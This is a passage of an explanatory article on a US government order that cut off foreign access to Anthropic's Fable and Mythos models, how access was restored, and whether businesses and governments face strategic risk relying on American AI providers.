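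A total shutdown was the only quick way to be sure of obeying the order, because identity checks would have taken time and still let some people through. If a service had 50 million foreign users and a passport check wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of them, 50,000 people would keep access that the order forbade.

The episode illustrates how precisely a provider can revoke access. Anthropic turned off two models and left the rest running, because it controls each model separately, but it could not sort hundreds of millions of people by citizenship on a Friday evening. It could also restore access to named organizations. On 26 June the government let it reopen Mythos to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

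The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers on the big cloud platforms may have waited longer, because Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

The settlement also inconvenienced honest users. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

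Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's own customers could reasonably ask for the same when a ban notice mentions only suspicious signals.

### Is a foreign provider a strategic risk?

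The June order showed foreign customers that Washington could take away an American model without warning. Kahn (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that even a temporary cut-off had made it look unwise to rely on such models for anything essential. Kahn wrote that this view was especially common in Europe, though many more American companies were also talking about open-weight models.

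For an ordinary business, the risk may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose a firm would lose $10,000 a day without Fable and sees a 10% chance each year of another 19-day shutdown. Its expected loss is $19,000 a year:

0.10 × 19 × $10,000 = $19,000

That could justify testing a second model in advance, but not spending millions on a private one. The actual loss in June was probably lower for most firms, because they could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening.

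An average is a poor guide for an army or a hospital system, which could lose access in the middle of a crisis. A government could also threaten a cut-off to win a trade dispute, without ever ordering one. Foreign customers have little influence over such decisions, and in June they could only wait while Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated.

A backup helps only if the decision that cuts off the main service can't cut off the backup too. A European bank that keeps OpenAI as its alternative to Anthropic protects itself against a dispute with either company, but not against an American order that covers both. A downloaded open-weight model would keep running under such an order. But Kahn pointed out that the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Western firms worry about their reputation and a possible American ban on using these models. Such a ban could force the bank's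 American branches to stop using its copy.

Companies can prepare for a loss of access at modest cost. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that sends requests to a frontier model, work out which employees can reach it, and check that a substitute meets their legal and contractual duties. A firm has much less time to do this if it discovers during a shutdown that its billing software depends on Fable.

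Governments have responded in different ways. Advisers to Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, were planning in July to reduce Britain's reliance on large American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarized. Kahn doubted that Britain could easily become a leader in AI without American technology. Unit 8200 reportedly planned a smaller change, moving from Microsoft to Amazon, which would still leave it dependent on an American company. The Pentagon tried to solve the problem through its contracts, and Hegseth required "any lawful use" language in every agreement for AI services.

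Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that Western governments agree on common AI standards in return for shared access to the technology. The June order took effect immediately, so the proposal would reassure foreign customers only if the US government also promised not to withdraw access at short notice.

Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say when a technology company wants to cut off a security agency. Such a rule might have slowed Microsoft down, but it would do little to reassure a foreign ministry, which would then depend on the goodwill of both the US government and the company. The ministry might prefer to run a weaker model on its own computers.
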